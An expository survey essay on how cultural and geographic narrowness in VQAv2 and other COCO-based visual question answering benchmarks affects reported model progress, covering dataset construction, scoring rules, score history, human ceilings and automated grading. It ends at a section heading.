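# Cultural and geographic bias in VQAv2 and similar visual question answering benchmarks, and what it does to reported progress

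## What visual question answering tests measure, and what is said against them

In visual question answering (VQA), an AI system receives a picture and a question about it in ordinary language, and must give the correct answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the form that many later tests follow, in which people look at photographs and write free-form questions about them, such as how many bikes are in a scene or what kind of cheese is on a pizza. VQAv2, the second edition of that test, takes its photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and was for years the standard measure of general ability at the task.

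Visual question answering includes several smaller tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (Kabir, Haque and colleagues, 2024) lists recognising objects, detecting whether something is present, counting, classifying the scene and naming attributes. One attribute is the colour of a bus, which almost anyone who sees the picture can name. A question such as "What is the name of this dish?", asked about a photograph of a festival meal, is harder. A person can see rice, leaves and something brown, but to name the dish they need to have been at such a meal or read about one.

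*Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on heritage sites in the Philippines, uses two distinctions from earlier work that help classify the dish question. The first is between naming a category (a castle) and naming a particular thing (Windsor Castle), and the second is between recognising what is in a picture and understanding what it means to the people who live with it. The bus question needs only ordinary recognition, while the dish question needs a specific name. A follow-up about why families eat the dish on that day would need knowledge that a photograph doesn't contain.

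### How models answer and how tests score them

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input. To answer a question about a picture, it encodes both as numbers and computes an answer from the combination. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built in 2015 could only choose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in its training data, which made up 82.67% of the answers there. It could not name a festival dish outside that list. Most of the models in later studies write their answers as text, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model has not been trained on examples from the test's own collection.

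Visual question answering tests are either multiple-choice or open-ended. In open-ended tests, the model produces its own answer, so scoring requires a way to decide whether, for example, "maroon" is acceptable for a red bus. VQAv2 compares the model's answer with those of ten people. The score is the number of matching human answers divided by 3, up to a maximum of 1. The scoring program calculates this score ten times, leaving out a different person each time, and averages the results to keep model scores comparable with human ones.

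If three of the ten people gave the same answer as the model, seven of the ten groups of nine contain all three matches, and the answer earns 1 in each. The other three groups contain only two matches, so the answer earns 2/3 in each. The average is (7 × 1 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.9. The same arithmetic gives 0.6 for two matches, 0.3 for one, and 1 for four or more. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example in which people were asked how someone is cutting vegetables. Four people wrote "diced", two "cubed" and one "with knife", so these answers earn 1, 0.6 and 0.3.

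The program compares exact strings of characters after light cleaning. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it puts everything in lower case, drops articles and turns number words into digits. It does not match synonyms, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten people agreed on the answer to only 33% of the VQAv2 questions they examined, and point out that even a perfect model could not reach 100%.

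So the rule measures agreement with ten particular people. Who they were hardly matters for the bus, but it matters a great deal for the festival dish. If none of them knew the dish, a model that names it correctly scores zero, while a model that answers "rice" may get full marks.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording but let models score by guessing. A model that picks blindly among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected score, which *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, defines as (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is one divided by the number of options. Guessing scores 0 on average, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than chance gets a negative score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.47 with four options and 0.20 with two.

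The correction assumes that a guesser has no preference among the options, so it can underestimate how well guessing does. The original VQA test also had a multiple-choice version with 18 options, where random guessing should be right about 5.6% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%, which is still 0.26 after the correction.

### The criticism and its four claims

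VQAv2 was created in response to misleading scores on the original VQA test. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that answering "yes" to every question in that test that began with "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. They warned that such patterns "can give a false impression that machines are making progress", and paired most questions with two similar pictures that have different answers. This made guessing from the question alone less accurate, but it did not change where the pictures came from, since both pictures in each pair are COCO photographs.

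Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *CVQA*, object that VQA models rely on datasets mostly in English and a few other major languages, "with images that are typically Western-centric". They say many multilingual tests have a similar problem because they translate the questions but keep the same pictures, "resulting in narrow cultural representation". Their own test uses pictures and questions from 30 countries. *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026) makes a similar criticism of newer general tests, which it describes as relying on the English-speaking web or on generic collections of objects.

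Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *VULCA-BENCH* that leading models exceed 75% on VQAv2, but that such tests mostly assess perception and "fail to evaluate *cultural understanding*". In their example, a model may correctly identify the flowers and the technique in a Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms but miss that the blossoms stand for resilience in adversity.

Addressing one of these objections need not address the other. Adding questions about the colour of buses in Lagos, for example, would widen the range of places but leave the questions as shallow as before. *VULCA-BENCH* mainly provides evidence about depth. Yu and colleagues had five models write critiques of artworks and counted how many expected topics each critique covered. Coverage was 31 to 40 percentage points lower for symbolism, history and aesthetics than for visual and technical description. But they also report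 that difficulty rose with depth in nearly the same way in every culture, with a mean correlation of 0.96 between the cultures' profiles. Interpretation is harder than description for Western art too, so the drop alone is not evidence of a Western bias.

Not everyone accepts that the general tests are narrow. Kabir and colleagues concede that such datasets do not capture all the visual variety of real life, but hold that "they achieve a close approximation". Whether that is right depends on whose life is meant, and the dispute is easier to follow once the criticism is split into four claims that need different evidence:

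- The pictures and questions in the standard tests come from a narrow range of cultures. Tracing the photographs and the question writers to their countries is enough to check this, and no model has to run.
- Models score lower on material from elsewhere. This is a difference in level, and a single model tested on two sets of pictures can show it.
- From older to newer models, scores rise more slowly on material from elsewhere. This is a difference in rate, and it takes at least two generations of models, each tested on both sets.
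- Developers who rely on narrow tests build narrower models as a result. Test scores alone cannot establish this. It takes evidence about how developers choose their training data and what happens when they choose differently.

### Why a lower score is not yet slower progress

A difference in score levels does not by itself show that the standard tests overstate progress, though critics often conclude that it does. Some hypothetical scores illustrate why.

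| | General test | Culturally diverse test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| New model, if progress is even | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| New model, if progress is uneven | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

With even progress, the new model gains 20 points on both tests but is still much worse on the diverse one. Its 80% on the general test therefore greatly overstates how well it serves the whole world, although the reported gain is accurate. Only the uneven row supports the charge that reported progress was overstated, because there the model gains 20 points on the general test but only 5 on the diverse test. A study that tested only the new model would find a gap in either case, and could not tell whether the gap had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

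Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, measured the distinction between level and progress for the simpler task of naming objects. They plot many models' accuracy on a given test against their accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test in that field, and take the slope of the line as the rate of progress. If the general test in the table replaces ImageNet, the diverse test has a slope of 1 under even progress and 0.25 under uneven progress. They call the ratio of two slopes the progress gap. Their measure of level, geographic disparity, is the largest difference in one model's accuracy between any two regions.

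Whether two gains count as equal depends on the scale used. A 20-point gain removes half of the errors if accuracy starts at 60%, but a third if it starts at 40%. If the diverse test has four options per question and the general test is open-ended, correcting for guessing also raises the 20-point gain on the diverse test to about 27 points, so progress there was faster than the raw figures suggest.

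Tests can also saturate, meaning that scores sit so close to a test's practical ceiling that it no longer separates good models from better ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated only when the differences among the top models lie within statistical noise and the scores are approaching the highest level observed. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which better models may later end. They found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 tests, but all 60 were text-only, so VQAv2 was not among them. They also note that saturation can be a good sign, because if the test is valid, the task may be solved.

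Saturation distorts comparisons of how fast models improve on general and culturally diverse tests. Once scores on the general test are near the ceiling, new models can hardly improve on them, so scores on the diverse test will seem to be catching up even if nobody has worked on cultural coverage. A fair comparison requires a period when scores on both tests could still rise substantially.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

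Suppose a model scores 80% on VQAv2 and 50% on a culturally diverse test. Attributing the 30-point gap to culture requires ruling out the other differences between the tests, and there are usually several.

Yes-or-no questions are easier than questions that ask for a name, so a test with more of them will produce higher scores wherever its pictures come from. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that question type affects comparisons within their own test. Some regions supplied simpler "what is" questions and others supplied questions that need deeper knowledge, so comparing countries "might not always be fair". They also acknowledge that the test lacks an English-centric baseline, which would be a matching set of questions about an English-speaking culture to compare with the rest.

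Two questions of the same type can still differ in difficulty, a problem psychologists have long faced with questionnaires in several languages. Scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing, a requirement called measurement invariance (*Lost in Translation*, 2026). One standard check is to see whether a question is equally hard for people of equal ability from different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports finding no systematic use of invariance testing on language-model tests. Yu and colleagues also leave it to future work.

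Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, come closest to a remedy, though for text-only questions. They tested roughly 80 models in 13 languages other than English, and warn that low accuracy on culture-specific questions "may simply reflect harder items". They assume that a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. Each question appears in both English and the local language, and they assume it is equally difficult in both, so the difficulty cancels when they compare the two.

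This also lets Zhang and colleagues separate command of a language from cultural knowledge. On questions with no cultural content, models' ability was on average 0.79 lower in the local language than in English. By their formula, a model that answers a question correctly half the time in English would do so about 31% of the time in the local language. When they subtracted this general gap from the difference between languages on culture-specific questions, the remainder favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language. A model can therefore score low on questions in Nepali, for example, even when it has the relevant cultural knowledge, so a comparison of cultures should keep the language fixed or measure its effect separately.

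The method is of limited use for VQA because difficulty cancels only when the same question appears twice. A question about a Dutch festival and one about a Nepali festival are different questions. If models do worse on the Nepali one, the formula cannot separate the difficulty of the question from the models' lack of knowledge about Nepal. Testing people on the same questions could help. If Nepalis find their question about as easy as the Dutch find theirs, difficulty becomes a much less likely explanation.

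Changing the answer format can shift scores by as much as the effect under study. When Romero and colleagues removed the answer options from the prompt, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, fell from 49.6% to 30% on the same questions.

Differences in training can produce a score gap in the same direction as the supposed cultural effect, and they are easy to overlook. VQAv2 has more than 443,000 training questions, and training on them raises a model's score on that test in particular. Goyal and colleagues measured this with MCB, the model that had won the 2016 VQA challenge. When trained on the original VQA dataset, MCB scored 54.22% on VQAv2. Training it on the same amount of VQAv2 data raised the score to 56.08%, and training it on the full VQAv2 set raised it to 59.14%. CVQA is too small to train on, so models are tested on it zero-shot, and part of any drop from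 VQAv2 to CVQA may come from this lack of training.

Human agreement limits how high a model can score. In the original VQA test, people who saw the picture scored 95.77% on yes-or-no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answer was neither yes or no nor a number. If neighbouring towns have different names for a dish, local people will also disagree about what to call it, and a model's score of 65% might be close to the best possible. Checking this requires human scores from the same region on the same questions.

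### Why country stands in for culture

Nearly all of these studies sort their pictures by country, and few explain why a country should count as a culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers on language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Researchers used a stand-in, most often region (37 papers) or language (35). In *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey, 72.8% of papers use language as the main stand-in, 22.2% use geography and 5% use something else.

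Datasets use countries to stand in for cultures mostly for practical reasons. Culture is an abstraction, as Adilazuarda and colleagues observe, and a dataset needs something concrete. Countries have borders, a photograph can carry a country label, and a project can recruit people who grew up in a place more easily than people who share a way of life. Romero and colleagues sorted their questions more finely, by pairs of country and language, which separates Javanese and Minangkabau speakers in Indonesia. They still call these pairs a proxy for culture, and suggest that common knowledge may also differ between cities and age groups.

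An average score for a country hides differences within it. Each person belongs to several cultures at once, by religion, class, region and profession, and Adilazuarda and colleagues add that research shaped by Western debates about diversity tends to overlook divisions such as caste. The people who contribute to a test are also seldom a cross-section of their country. CVQA's contributors came through the organisers' own research networks and were mostly between 18 and 30. A model could do well on the parts of Indian life such people photograph but fail on a village kitchen, and the score for India would not show it.

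The usual contrast between "Western" and "non-Western" is even coarser. Adilazuarda and colleagues call it sociologically problematic, since the West contains as many cultural groups as anywhere else, but useful for showing that models represent non-Western practices poorly. The contrast also obscures why a model fails. Homes in two countries differ in income as well as custom, so a model that fails on a photograph of a kitchen may do so because it doesn't recognize a kind of stove that poor households use in many countries.

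## Where the pictures, questions and answers of VQAv2 came from

Researchers built VQAv2 in stages, starting with the COCO photographs in 2014. In 2015, paid online workers wrote questions and answers about the photographs, and in 2016 other workers matched most of the questions with a second photograph from the same collection. None of the published procedures includes balancing the photographs by country.

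### Choosing the photographs

For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted pictures of ordinary objects in cluttered everyday scenes, rather than objects posed alone in the middle of the frame. They took candidate categories from an older test, PASCAL VOC, from common English words for visible objects, and from several children aged 4 to 8, whom they asked to name everything they could see indoors and outdoors. The co-authors scored each of the resulting 272 candidates from 1 to 5, based on how common and useful it was and how much it differed from the rest. They dropped most categories for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find, and ended with 91.

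Which objects count as common depends on who is choosing. The 272 candidates include a dollar bill, field goal posts, pancakes and a basketball hoop, but not rice, noodles, chopsticks or a rickshaw. The final list has both a baseball bat and a baseball glove. Most of its entries, such as person, chair, dog and bus, are familiar almost everywhere, but the list gave nobody a reason to look for objects that are common in Dhaka and rare in Seattle.

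Lin and colleagues found the photographs by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of categories, such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone mostly returns portraits of dogs. They also paired objects with 40 kinds of scene, including kitchen, market, parking lot and church, but not mosque or temple. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, removed unsuitable results. The researchers kept at most five photographs taken by the same person within a short period, which prevented single albums from dominating but did nothing to spread the collection across countries. The final collection had 328,000 photographs.

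### Writing the questions and answers

Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 of these photographs and had Mechanical Turk workers write three questions about each, 614,163 in all. In pilot studies, they asked people to stump a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and they kept the robot prompt because it led to the most interesting questions. In the final instructions, they asked workers for a question that the robot probably could not answer but that "any human can easily answer while looking at the scene".

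That rule excludes most local knowledge. A question about the name of a festival dish breaks the rule, because most people in the world could not answer it easily. So the test would have contained few such questions even if its photographs had come evenly from every country.

Ten other workers then answered each question in a few words. They were instructed to answer as most other people would, and to make their best guess if they did not know something specific, such as the breed of a dog. When an object is unfamiliar, these instructions encourage workers to converge on a plausible guess, which counts as correct under the scoring rule.

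Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report which countries their workers lived in. The instructions, questions and answers were in English, which narrows down the possible countries but doesn't identify them.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) give indirect evidence about the workers' background in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*. In VQAv2's answers, they found that about 65% of the nationalities appearing with "Black" or "African" were American, and 42% of those appearing with "Asian" or "Oriental" were Chinese. They call this "probably the result of a US-centric annotation process". The 65% includes the answer "African American", an American term, which suggests that many workers thought in American terms. But if many of the photographs came from the United States, "American" would often be the right answer and a worker in any country might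 give it, so these figures can't separate the effect of the workers' background from that of the pictures' origin.

### Adding a second picture

Goyal and colleagues added the second pictures to counter guessing from the question alone, not to make the pictures more geographically varied. In the original test, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those that began "How many".

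An image-recognition network turned every COCO photograph into a list of numbers, and a program found the 24 photographs whose numbers were closest to the original's. A worker saw these 24 with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new picture had to have a woman in it. Ten new workers then answered the question about the new picture.

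Workers found no suitable partner picture for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the object was too small for the program to match and sometimes because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer was the same for the new picture as for the old one.

The finished dataset has about 1.1 million picture-question pairs, including 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing. The answers became much less predictable. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread within each type of question, rose by 56% on average. But the questions still dated from 2015, and the most common answer to "what sport" only changed from tennis to baseball.

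In the original test, 38.37% of the questions have yes-or-no answers, 12.31% have a number as the answer, and the remaining 49% or so have other answers. The shares in VQAv2 are similar, at about 41% yes or no, 11% number and 48% other in the test set. These shares are calculated from the scores that Goyal and colleagues report for several models, since a model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the three types, weighted by their shares.

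### Mapping the photographs

Flickr stores a location for some of its photographs. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues used these locations to make density maps of COCO and two other large collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They compared the maps with one of world population and concluded that the collections "severely undersample" several populous regions, in particular Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

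The density map is direct evidence that COCO's photographs come from a narrow range of places, but it covers only photographs for which Flickr could supply a location. If people in India attach locations to their photographs less often than people in Germany, the map understates India's share. The difference in habits would have to be very large to account for the whole imbalance, which is possible but would need separate evidence. The map also gives no percentages, so it shows that COCO has far too few photographs from India for India's population, but not whether the share is 5% or 0.5%.

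Hirota and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 9.2 times as many images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people in COCO. This ratio is only weak evidence about where the photographs were taken, because it could result from having few photographs from Africa and India or from having few of Black Americans.

COCO does look varied in the types of scene it shows. For *OK-VQA*, Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019) ran a program that recognises 365 types of scene on the 14,031 COCO photographs in their test. It found every type except hunting lodge, mansion, movie theater, ruin and volcano. But a collection can contain hundreds of types of scene and still draw nearly all its kitchens from a few countries. Kabir and colleagues write that general datasets come close to the visual variety of real life. That may be true of types of scene, but the map is evidence against it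 for places.

### Searching with English words

DeVries and colleagues also blame the language of the searches. Most collections of this kind start from a list of English words, and researchers then look for photographs whose owners tagged them with those words. These searches miss photographs tagged only in Hindi, even when they show what the researchers want. Some clothes, events and household items have no English name, so no one searches for them.

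DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for a series of English nouns and then for their exact Hindi translations, and the top results were clearly different. They note that an Indian wedding looks very different from an American one. A model that learned the word "wedding" from English-tagged photographs might therefore fail to recognize a wedding in Jaipur.

The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't measure its effect. DeVries and colleagues print selected examples, but don't count how many results differed or estimate how many COCO photographs a search in several languages would have replaced. They suggest geography and language as reasons why recognition systems did worse on household objects from poorer countries, but they didn't rebuild a collection to check. Their examples also can't separate the effect of search language from the effect of who uses Flickr. If few people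 in rural Bihar post there in any language, Hindi search terms would add few pictures of rural Bihar. Repeating COCO's searches in ten languages and mapping the results would show how much of the imbalance comes from language.

### Tests that share COCO's photographs

Many other tests use the same photographs. Kabir and colleagues list seven general datasets for visual question answering, and all seven take their pictures from COCO. Tests that require outside knowledge often do the same. Zou and Xie (2021), in *A Survey on VQA*, report that OK-VQA and two smaller tests of this kind use COCO pictures, as does FM-IQA, which has questions in Chinese.

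| Test | Pictures | Questions | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-QA | 123,000 | 118,000 | a program, from picture descriptions |
| Visual Genome | 108,000 | 1.7 million | online workers |
| Visual7W | 47,000 | 327,000 | online workers |
| TDIUC | 167,000 | 1.65 million | people and programs |
| GQA | 113,000 | 22.7 million | a program, from Visual Genome's descriptions of its pictures |
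| OK-VQA | 14,000 | 14,000 | online workers |
| FM-IQA | 158,000 | 316,000 | people writing in Chinese |
| xGQA | 398 | 12,578 per language | students translating GQA |

GQA takes its pictures from Visual Genome, whose photographs Hirota and colleagues describe as the overlap between COCO and another large collection. TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in pictures, uses Open Images instead. DeVries and colleagues mapped that collection too, and it underrepresents many of the same regions.

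A model that scores well on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA has therefore answered three sets of questions about one stock of photographs. This overlap may also raise scores. *MaXM* (2022), which presents a multilingual test, trained a model on questions about COCO pictures and ran it on xGQA. The model beat earlier ones in every language except English, although it had not trained on GQA's English questions as they had. *MaXM* attributes this to the photographs that VQAv2 and xGQA share. It did not test that explanation by changing the pictures, so the model may have done better for other reasons.

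xGQA is a clear case of a test that is multilingual without being geographically broader. Pfeiffer, Geigle and colleagues (2021), in *xGQA*, had university students translate GQA questions into their native languages: German, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Bengali, Korean and Chinese. Other native speakers spot-checked the results. The 398 photographs stayed the same, and the answers stayed in English. A question such as "Who is wearing jeans?" becomes a Bengali sentence about a picture that the researchers behind COCO found with English search terms.

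This makes xGQA a good test of language. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that models trained on English questions scored about 38 points lower on average in the other languages. The pictures cannot explain the drop because they were identical across languages. For the same reason, xGQA cannot show whether a model does worse on photographs from Bangladesh. Researchers still use it to compare multilingual models, as in *Centurio* (2025).

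FM-IQA goes slightly further, because people wrote its questions in Chinese from the start. They could ask about anything in the photographs, but the photographs came from COCO.

### How many of the questions depend on culture

None of this proves that VQAv2 scores would change much with photographs from elsewhere. Many of its questions ask about things that people everywhere see in much the same way. Questions that begin "what color", "how many" or "is there" make up almost 23% of those in the original test. *Visual Genome* (2016) reports that 87% of answers are single words for objects, attributes or quantities. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) concludes that most of the questions require little more than visual information.

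A model that can count buses in Ohio can probably count them in Lagos, and a test of basic perception arguably does not need to cover wedding customs. Geographic bias matters more for objects that look different from place to place, because a model has to find a rickshaw in the picture before it can name its colour.

Judgements about how easy a question is can also hide the cultural knowledge it requires. Agrawal and colleagues had ten workers judge the youngest age at which a person could answer each of about 10,000 questions. According to Marino and colleagues, a child of 10 or younger could answer more than 78% of these questions, which they take as a sign that the questions need very little background knowledge. But one question that workers thought suitable for children aged 9 to 12 was "What is the name of the white shape under the batter?", which is easy for a child who has grown up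 with baseball but hard for most adults in Kenya.

The most frequent answers show a similar skew. In the list that Agrawal and colleagues published for the original test, "baseball" appears 10,299 times and "soccer" 2,504 times. The top 250 answers include "pizza", "hot dog" and "donut" but not "rice" or "cricket", and Christmas is the only religious festival among them. These answers partly reflect the choice of COCO categories, since a search for baseball gloves returns pictures of baseball games. They are also a small share of all answers, 38% of which are "yes" or "no".

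Hirota and colleagues found that 799 of 658,000 questions in VQAv2, or 0.12%, contain the word "race" or "ethnicity", and some of those are about horse races. This is the closest thing to a count of the dataset's cultural content, but it leaves out questions about food, clothes, religion or holidays unless they use one of the two words.

OK-VQA offers a rough comparison, because Marino and colleagues asked workers for questions that need outside knowledge, and had five workers sort each question by topic. Even there, geography, history, language and culture together make up just 3% of the questions, according to *FilterRAG* (2025). The test set has 141 of these questions, and *Reasoning over Vision and Language* (2021) points out that some are far from the topic, such as one about which fruit grows on the trees in a picture. "Prom" and "illinois" are among the answers most typical of the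 category. Questions about food and sport, which make up another 27%, can also involve culture, so 3% is probably too low an estimate of OK-VQA's cultural content. VQAv2 probably has less, because its instructions told workers to ask what any human can easily answer.

Suppose one VQAv2 question in twenty depends on local knowledge. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 95%. If its successor got half of them right, the score would rise by only 2.5 points, and a gain of that size from better counting would look the same in the total score.

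## How scores on VQAv2 rose, and where its ceiling lies

The best scores on VQAv2 rose from about 62% in 2017 to about 84% in 2022, and passed the average human score in 2021. Goyal and colleagues divided the test questions into four parts, and developers usually report results on the one called "test-standard".

### From 62% to 84%

Goyal and colleagues reported the first scores on VQAv2. A program that answered "yes" to everything scored 25.98%, and one given only the question scored 44.26%. MCB, the winner of the 2016 challenge, scored 62.27%.

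*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) describes the system that won the 2017 challenge. The system first located objects and other notable regions in the picture, then gave each region a weight that depended on the question. Thirty such models together scored 70.34%.

From 2019, developers pretrained models on millions of captioned pictures, then trained them further on VQAv2's own questions, a step called fine-tuning. In *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021) list the results of many such models alongside those of their own system, AliceMind-MMU. In *Image as a Foreign Language*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) do the same for later models and their own BEiT-3.

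| Year | Model | Score on test-standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MCB | 62.27% |
| 2017 | Challenge winner (30 models) | 70.34% |
| 2019 | ViLBERT | 70.92% |
| 2019 | LXMERT | 72.54% |
| 2020 | UNITER | 74.02% |
| 2021 | VinVL | 76.60% |
| 2021 | SimVLM | 80.34% |
| 2021 | AliceMind-MMU (46 models and two special modules) | 81.26% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 82.30% |
| 2022 | BEiT-3 | 84.03% |

BEiT-3 has 1.9 billion parameters. In pretraining, it learned to fill in hidden words and image patches, using data that included 21 million image-caption pairs. For VQAv2, Wang and colleagues then trained it to choose among the 3,129 most frequent answers. On test-dev, another part of the test set, Google's PaLI scored 84.30% and BEiT-3 84.19%, according to the 2023 survey *Visual Question Answering*. The record probably rose further, since *PaLI-X* (2023) reports that a larger model improved significantly on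 visual question answering.

Between MCB and AliceMind-MMU, accuracy rose from 79% to 94% on yes-or-no questions, from 38% to 72% on questions answered with a number, and from 53% to 73% on the rest. Weighted by each type's share of the test, these gains account for about 6, 4 and 9 points of the 19-point overall rise.

Rare question types have little effect on overall accuracy. According to Kabir and colleagues, a 15% improvement on questions that begin with "is" or "are" in the original VQA test adds more than 5% to overall accuracy, while answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would add only 4.1%.

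### Why people score only 81%

Yan and colleagues report that people score 80.83% on VQAv2's test-standard split, with 95.48% on yes-or-no questions, 81.29% on number questions and only 67.97% on other questions. *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016) reports a human score of 83.30% on the original VQA test.

These scores are low because people disagree even when nobody is wrong. Suppose ten people name the colour of a sofa, and five write "brown", three "tan" and two "beige". The scoring rule compares each person's answer with the other nine, so each "brown" earns 1, each "tan" 2/3 and each "beige" 1/3, for an average of 0.77. A model that has learned that people usually write "brown" earns 1, which is above the human average even if the model is no better at identifying the sofa's colour.

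AliceMind-MMU's lead over the human score fits this explanation. The model scored about 2 points below people on yes-or-no questions and 9 points below them on number questions. Its lead came entirely from the remaining questions, where people disagree most and it scored 72.67%.

The system's lead also came from targeting specific kinds of VQAv2 question. Yan and colleagues grouped the questions that their main system answered with low confidence, found that many involved reading text or clocks, and built a module for each. On test-dev, adding the text module raised the score from 80.05% to 81.00%, and adding the clock module raised it to 81.27%. Without the two modules, the system would probably have stayed just below the human level.

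A model with an average near the human score can still do much better or worse than people on particular skills. Yan and colleagues sorted 1,000 validation questions by the ability they required. On the 74 that involved reading text, AliceMind-MMU scored 52% and people 77%. On the 70 that required specialised recognition, such as identifying the breed of a dog or the style of a piece of furniture, the model scored 68% and people 60%.

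In one of their examples, the system identified a meal as Chinese from the rice and dishes on the table. They remark that people familiar with Chinese cuisine could do the same, while others might not. The human score therefore reflects what a group of online workers knew, and people who know the food in the picture might score much higher.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, showed that a model can score near human level on VQAv2 and still be unreliable at answering questions about pictures. They asked people to interact with one of the best models and find, for each picture, a question it answered wrongly. A wide range of other leading models also did poorly on these questions. The scores are low partly because only questions that a model had answered wrongly were included, but they show that the remaining mistakes were easy for people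 to find.

### The highest possible score

Since the human score is an average, models can exceed it. The upper limit depends on how many questions have an answer that enough people gave for it to earn full marks. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* that a model restricted to the usual 3,129 answers would score 92.9% on the validation questions if it always gave the best available answer.

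The list contains an answer to about 98% of these questions, so missing answers account for only about 2 of the points lost. Most of the other 5 points must come from questions on which people's answers varied too widely. A model free to write any answer could therefore reach about 95% at most.

A model could hardly reach even 92.9%, because it would have to predict which of several reasonable answers the ten annotators preferred. BEiT-3 scored about 9 points below this limit, although on a different part of the data. Nobody has established how many of those points reflect mistakes about the picture.

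Disagreement can also raise a model's score. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that 38% of the yes-or-no questions in their sample had both "yes" and "no" among the human answers. In one VQAv2 example, from Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, four people thought a kite was flying high enough and six thought it wasn't, so either answer gets full marks. But four of the five new people who evaluated the answer "yes" called it wrong.

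### Correct answers in other words

Exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer that none of the ten people wrote. Fine-tuned models largely avoid this problem because they learn VQAv2's answer style, in which 89% of answers are a single word. A general-purpose model tested zero-shot hasn't learned that style and may output "there is a boat on the street" where the human answers include "boat on land". It can therefore score below a smaller fine-tuned model even if it interprets more pictures correctly.

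Yu and colleagues say the leading models score above 75% on VQAv2. If general-purpose models really score in the high 70s, a 2022 model with 1.9 billion parameters still beats them, and differences in wording are one likely reason.

Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues showed that the grading method can reverse a ranking. They compared two versions of ViLBERT, one that chose answers from a fixed list and one that wrote its own. The fixed-list version usually scored higher with exact matching, but when people graded the same answers, the version that wrote its own did better on all the test sets. Human grading raised scores by up to 33.5 points, and the increase was usually larger when the model had trained on a different dataset from the one used to test it.

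Mañas and colleagues tried to improve grading at low cost. Their method, LAVE, replaces string matching with a language model judge. The judge receives the question, the human answers, the tested model's answer and eight worked examples, but not the picture. It writes a short justification and then gives a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

The test of the method used about 22,000 answers from four models to questions in VQAv2, OK-VQA and Visual Genome. Five people judged whether each answer was correct. Of all the answers, 16.33% seemed right to at least four of the five people but scored below 0.5 under exact matching. Another 1.72% had the opposite error: exact matching scored them above 0.5, but people rejected them.

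The researchers then examined 400 of the answers that exact matching had wrongly marked down. The most common reason, in 34% of cases, was that the question had several good answers. In another 28% the answer was more or less detailed than the reference answers, and in 21% it was a synonym. One model identified a flag as "american" and received no credit because the reference answers were "usa" and "united states of america".

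With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 68.91 with human judgement, compared with 60.13 for exact matching, where 100 is perfect agreement. The advantage was smaller on VQAv2, where ten reference answers per question already allow for some variety. For answers by BLIP-2, tested zero-shot, using LAVE instead of exact matching raised the correlation from 71.54 to 74.25 on VQAv2, but from 41.19 to 60.19 on Visual Genome, which has one reference answer per question. For a model fine-tuned on Visual Genome and tested on VQAv2, exact matching correlated slightly better with human judgement than LAVE did.

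So exact matching understates ability, but the 16% figure can't be used to correct a VQAv2 score, because it covers three datasets and four models. The judge, GPT-3.5, also makes mistakes. For example, it accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

A judge of this kind is little help when none of the ten people recognised the festival dish, because it relies on their answers. LAVE also discards any human answer less than a quarter as frequent as the most common one. If eight people write "rice" and one writes the name of the dish, LAVE drops the name before judging. All the people whose judgements served as the standard also had to be in the United States or Canada.

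### How much of a score comes from matching training data

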